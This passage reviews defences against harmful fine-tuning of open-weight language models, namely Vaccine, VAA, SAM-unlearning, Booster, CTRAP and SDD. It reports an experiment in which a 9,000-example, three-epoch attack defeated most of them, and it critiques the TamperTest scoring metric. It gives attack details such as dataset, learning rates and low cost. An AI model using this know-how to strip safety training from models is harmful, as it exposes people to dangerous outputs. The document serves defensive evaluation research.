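SAM-unlearning comes from research on unlearning, which tries to make a model lose particular knowledge. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, showed that one pass over 20 to 60 examples could restore dangerous biological knowledge that a leading method had suppressed. Their remedy uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique that looks for weights whose close neighbours also have a low loss:

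max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of forget loss(w + δ) + λ × retain loss(w)

The forget loss is low when the model no longer produces the unwanted text, and the retain loss is low when it still performs well on other tasks. To a first approximation, the perturbation adds a penalty of ρ times the length of the forget loss's gradient. Vaccine's penalty has the same form but uses the gradient with respect to hidden states. Fan and colleagues report that the technique consistently improved resistance to relearning.

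SAM-unlearning was built to remove knowledge of a subject, so Zloczower and colleagues had to adapt it to test refusals. They used harmful answers as the text to forget. Their results apply to this adaptation, and the original method might do better or worse at removing knowledge.

### Simulating an attack: Booster and CTRAP

*Booster* is a later defence from the team behind Vaccine. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, observed that the loss on harmful answers drops quickly during an attack, and they trained the model to slow that drop:

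total loss = L(w) + λ × (h(w) − h(w′))

Here h is the loss on harmful answers, and w′ is the model's weights after one simulated step of fixed length α down the harmful gradient. If that step would reduce the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.6, the difference of 0.4 is multiplied by λ (5 by default) and adds 2 to the total. Each update needs three gradient calculations, which raised the time for safety training from 0.54 to 1.86 hours. The step length needs careful tuning. With 10% harmful data, the harmful score was 8.3% for an α of 0.1 and 72.4% for 0.5, compared with 33.7% for ordinary safety training.

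Several fine-tuning steps can do much more harm than the first step suggests, so a defence that simulates only one step can miss the danger. Suppose a model has a single weight w, its harmful loss is 4 − w³, and the developer releases it at w = 0.1, where the curve is almost flat. With a learning rate of 1, the first step moves w only to 0.13 and lowers the loss by about 0.001. But the slope gets steeper as w grows, and by the fifth step w is about 1.3 and the loss has fallen from 4.0 to 1.8.

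CTRAP, short for "collapse trap", also simulates one harmful step, but trains the model to break down after it. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, argued that a capable model can relearn almost anything a defence removes, so a defence should disable its general abilities instead. The loss is

total loss = L(w) + λ × collapse loss(w′)

The collapse loss is the average of −log p("error") over the tokens of ordinary conversations, so it is low if the model would write "error" whatever the context. Training therefore favours weights that work normally as released but would produce this output after a harmful fine-tuning step. In one example from the paper, the attacked model answered a question with "There are no" and then repeated "error" until the end. Fine-tuning on three harmless tasks did not trigger the collapse, and average accuracy on each task stayed within one point of the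 accuracy without the defence.

Yi and colleagues also report that the collapse loss rose during harmful training, and they take this as a sign that the trap was working. But by their own definition, the loss should fall when the trap works. The sample answers show that the model did sometimes collapse, though it is unclear what their loss curves measure.

### SDD: unrelated answers to harmful requests

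Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) proposed a simpler form of self-destruction in *SDD*. SDD (self-degraded defence) fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with good answers to unrelated questions. For example, the model might respond to a question about how to kill a person by explaining how to make coffee. An attacker's training has to replace these answers with harmful ones. The researchers expect this to damage the model's general ability to write well, because it makes well-written answers less likely.

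This does not necessarily follow. A model can learn to stop giving a coffee recipe in reply to a question about murder and still give the recipe to someone who asks for it. The paper supports the idea with a theorem that harmful training lowers general ability in a simplified model under some conditions. The theorem does not prove that SDD creates those conditions in a real language model.

### How much training the original tests allowed

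Results in some of the original papers already suggested that protection fades as an attack grows. The table gives the smallest and largest attack in one series of tests from each of three papers. Attack size counts a harmful example each time it is used in training, so 100 examples used in five passes count as 500.

| Defence | Size of attack | Harmful score without the defence | Harmful score with it |
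|---|---|---|---|
| VAA | 100 → 500 | 27.7% → 32.9% | 14.6% → 20.0% |
| Booster | 1,000 → 5,000 | 13.6% → 75.3% | 3.8% → 50.9% |
| CTRAP | 2,000 → 10,000 | 7.1% → 65.5% | 2.7% → 11.3% |

The rows are not comparable, because the papers used different models and training methods, and only the CTRAP attacks used purely harmful data. But all three defences did worse against the larger attack. CTRAP's score stayed below 3% up to an attack size of 6,000 and then began to climb, so the tests may have stopped just as the defence was starting to fail.

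### The attack and what it measured

Zloczower and colleagues ran an attack of size 27,000 by the same count. They trained each model on 9,000 harmful requests and answers from BeaverTails for three epochs (3,375 steps), with no harmless data mixed in. They used LoRA and ran every attack at three peak learning rates, 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. The lowest is the rate used in the Booster and CTRAP papers, and the highest is ten times as large.

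The researchers prepared six defended versions each of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Zephyr 7B, one with each of Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. They attacked every defended version at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and also attacked the original chat models for comparison.

The researchers saved 21 checkpoints per run, spaced more closely at the start. At each one, the model answered 1,000 harmful requests that were not in the training data. A small language model trained as a StrongREJECT judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it was for the harmful request. They also measured capability as average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions from four standard tests.

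### Harm rose in every run

Harmfulness was higher at the end of training than at release in all 72 defended runs. The increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520 and averaged 0.372.

The defences failed most clearly on Llama 3.1. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions ended with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended with 0.528. These scores are well below 1, but the undefended score is roughly the most this attack could achieve, so the defences had almost no effect by the end. Scores this high also mean that CTRAP and SDD had not made the model useless, because the judge gives little credit for nonsense.

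Four other results at the highest learning rate show how much the outcome varied.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness, release → end | Capability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | peak of 0.363, ending at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

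The attack on Vaccine made the model both more harmful and better at the capability questions. CTRAP was meant to cause total collapse, but Zephyr lost only about an eighth of its measured capability and still became about as harmful as the attacked versions of Llama 3.1.

The largest loss of capability in the table occurred with VAA, an anchoring defence with no mechanism for destroying a model. On Qwen3, capability fell to 0.255, close to chance on questions that mostly have four options. Harmfulness also fell from its peak in that run, probably because the model was losing the ability to write useful answers of any kind. But an attacker could have stopped at an earlier checkpoint and kept a more harmful model.

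Only VAA on Zephyr held throughout the attack at all three learning rates. But the defended model started with a capability of only 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the original Zephyr, so part of its safety may come from being a weaker model. Few developers would accept that loss of capability in a product. On Llama 3.1, VAA gave almost no protection by the end of the attack at the highest learning rate, so the Zephyr result doesn't show that VAA is reliable in general.

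Longer training alone probably did not defeat most of the defences. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. That epoch included 9,000 harmful examples, more than the largest VAA and Booster attacks in the table of original tests. During the first epoch, longer training also meant more distinct examples, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of training length and number of examples. It also did not repeat, on the same models, the smaller attacks originally used to test each defence, which would have shown whether the defences worked as published before they failed.

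### What the experiment leaves open

Each run used a single random seed. Qi and colleagues found that results for RepNoise and TAR varied widely between seeds, so individual figures here could change with a different seed. This matters less for the overall finding, because an attacker can run several attempts and keep the most harmful model. Further seeds could only make the worst result for each defence worse.

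All the harmful data came from one dataset, and the attack had one objective. The researchers also built the defended models themselves, mostly with the original developers' code, and a defence with poorly chosen settings would look weaker than it is. They chose the settings for four of the six defences partly by accuracy on the same 600 questions they later used to track capability, so the measured starting capability of those models may be slightly too high.

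The sample of defences is also incomplete. The researchers did not test any defence that works by altering representations, including RepNoise, which is one of the fifteen defences in the classification. Circuit breakers and Safety Bottleneck Regularization are not in the classification. Safety Bottleneck Regularization would not fit this test anyway, because it needs a provider to run the fine-tuning.

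Another limit is that the experiment stopped after three epochs, so VAA on Zephyr might still fail in a fourth. The experiment also does not measure the minimum effort an attacker needs. The learning rate rose slowly over the first 337 steps because the schedule was set for the full run, and an attacker planning a short attack would choose a faster one.

### Why the developer cannot just train longer

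Training the defence for longer in response does not extend what its loss covers. Booster, for example, simulates only one harmful step, however many updates the developer runs.

The developer could simulate longer attacks, but this takes far more computation than the attacker needs. If the defence takes 1,000 training steps and each one simulates the full attack of 3,375 steps, the developer runs nearly 3.4 million simulated steps, while the attacker runs 3,375. If the attacker trains for twice as long, the developer would have to simulate nearly 3.4 million more steps to match.

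Preparing for larger perturbations has a different drawback, because a model that resists every large change to its weights would also resist harmless fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons people download open models. In the original Vaccine tests, accuracy on the customer's task fell as the perturbation budget grew.

This problem is worse because the developer has to choose a defence before release and cannot change copies that people have already downloaded, while the attacker can adapt to the published method. A defence for open weights therefore has to hold against the largest budget that a plausible attacker would spend, and that budget need not be large. Three passes over 9,000 examples would cost less than four Canadian dollars at the price Rosati and colleagues estimated for attacks on RepNoise.

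Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) showed in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that simple attacks could get past defences against fine-tuning without any fine-tuning, so some attackers may not need a training budget.

### Scoring a whole attack with one number

Curves of harmfulness and capability are informative but hard to rank. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, proposed a way to reduce them to a single number. Their benchmark, TamperTest, is separate from the similarly named TamperBench. It fine-tunes a model on biology texts for 500 steps and tests it every 100 steps. Safety is the share of questions about dangerous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The score at step t is

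score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

The tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the area under this score over the whole attack. The published values are consistent with scaling the attack's length to 1, which would make the TRI an average score between 0 and 1.

Suppose two models stay at a capability of 0.6 while their safety falls from 0.7 to 0.3. Model A's safety stays at 0.7 until step 400 and reaches 0.3 at step 500. Model B's safety reaches 0.3 by step 100 and stays there.

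| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of model A | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Score of model B | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Averaging the scores at the two ends of each interval, and then averaging the five intervals, gives a TRI of about 0.40 for model A and 0.20 for model B. Testing only at steps 0 and 500 would have rated them equal. Multiplying safety by capability also prevents a broken model from scoring well just because it gets the dangerous questions wrong. A model with a safety of 0.9 and a capability of 0.15 scores only 0.135.

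Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models. Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence against fine-tuning, came first with 0.358. Versions of Llama 3 8B scored 0.321 with latent adversarial training, 0.297 with circuit breakers, and 0.145 with TAR, which came last (the text of the paper gives 0.161). The closest undefended model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.316. Most of these gaps are too small to mean much, because changing the attacker's batch size alone moved the Llama 3.1 score by 0.022.

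TAR's result shows why the score multiplies safety by capability. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. On the dangerous biology questions, a safety of 0.917 means about 8% correct answers, while guessing among four options would give 25%. The model was apparently failing to give valid answers, so its high safety is little evidence of what it knew.

TRI can also give very different models similar scores. A model that guessed every answer at random would have a safety of about 0.75 and a capability of about 0.25. Its TRI would be roughly 0.19, higher than TAR's and about the same as the undefended Llama 3.2 1B's (0.194). A very capable model that knows a lot of dangerous biology can score as well as a weaker one that knows little. For example, a model with a safety of 0.4 and a capability of 0.8 scores 0.32, and so does one with a safety of 0.64 and a capability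 of 0.5.

The measure is also biased against defences that work by self-destruction. If CTRAP worked perfectly, harmful training would drive the model's capability towards zero, and CTRAP's score would fall even though the attacker had gained nothing. Such a defence should destroy capability during harmful training but preserve it during harmless fine-tuning, so a fair test would have to run both kinds of training and report the results separately.
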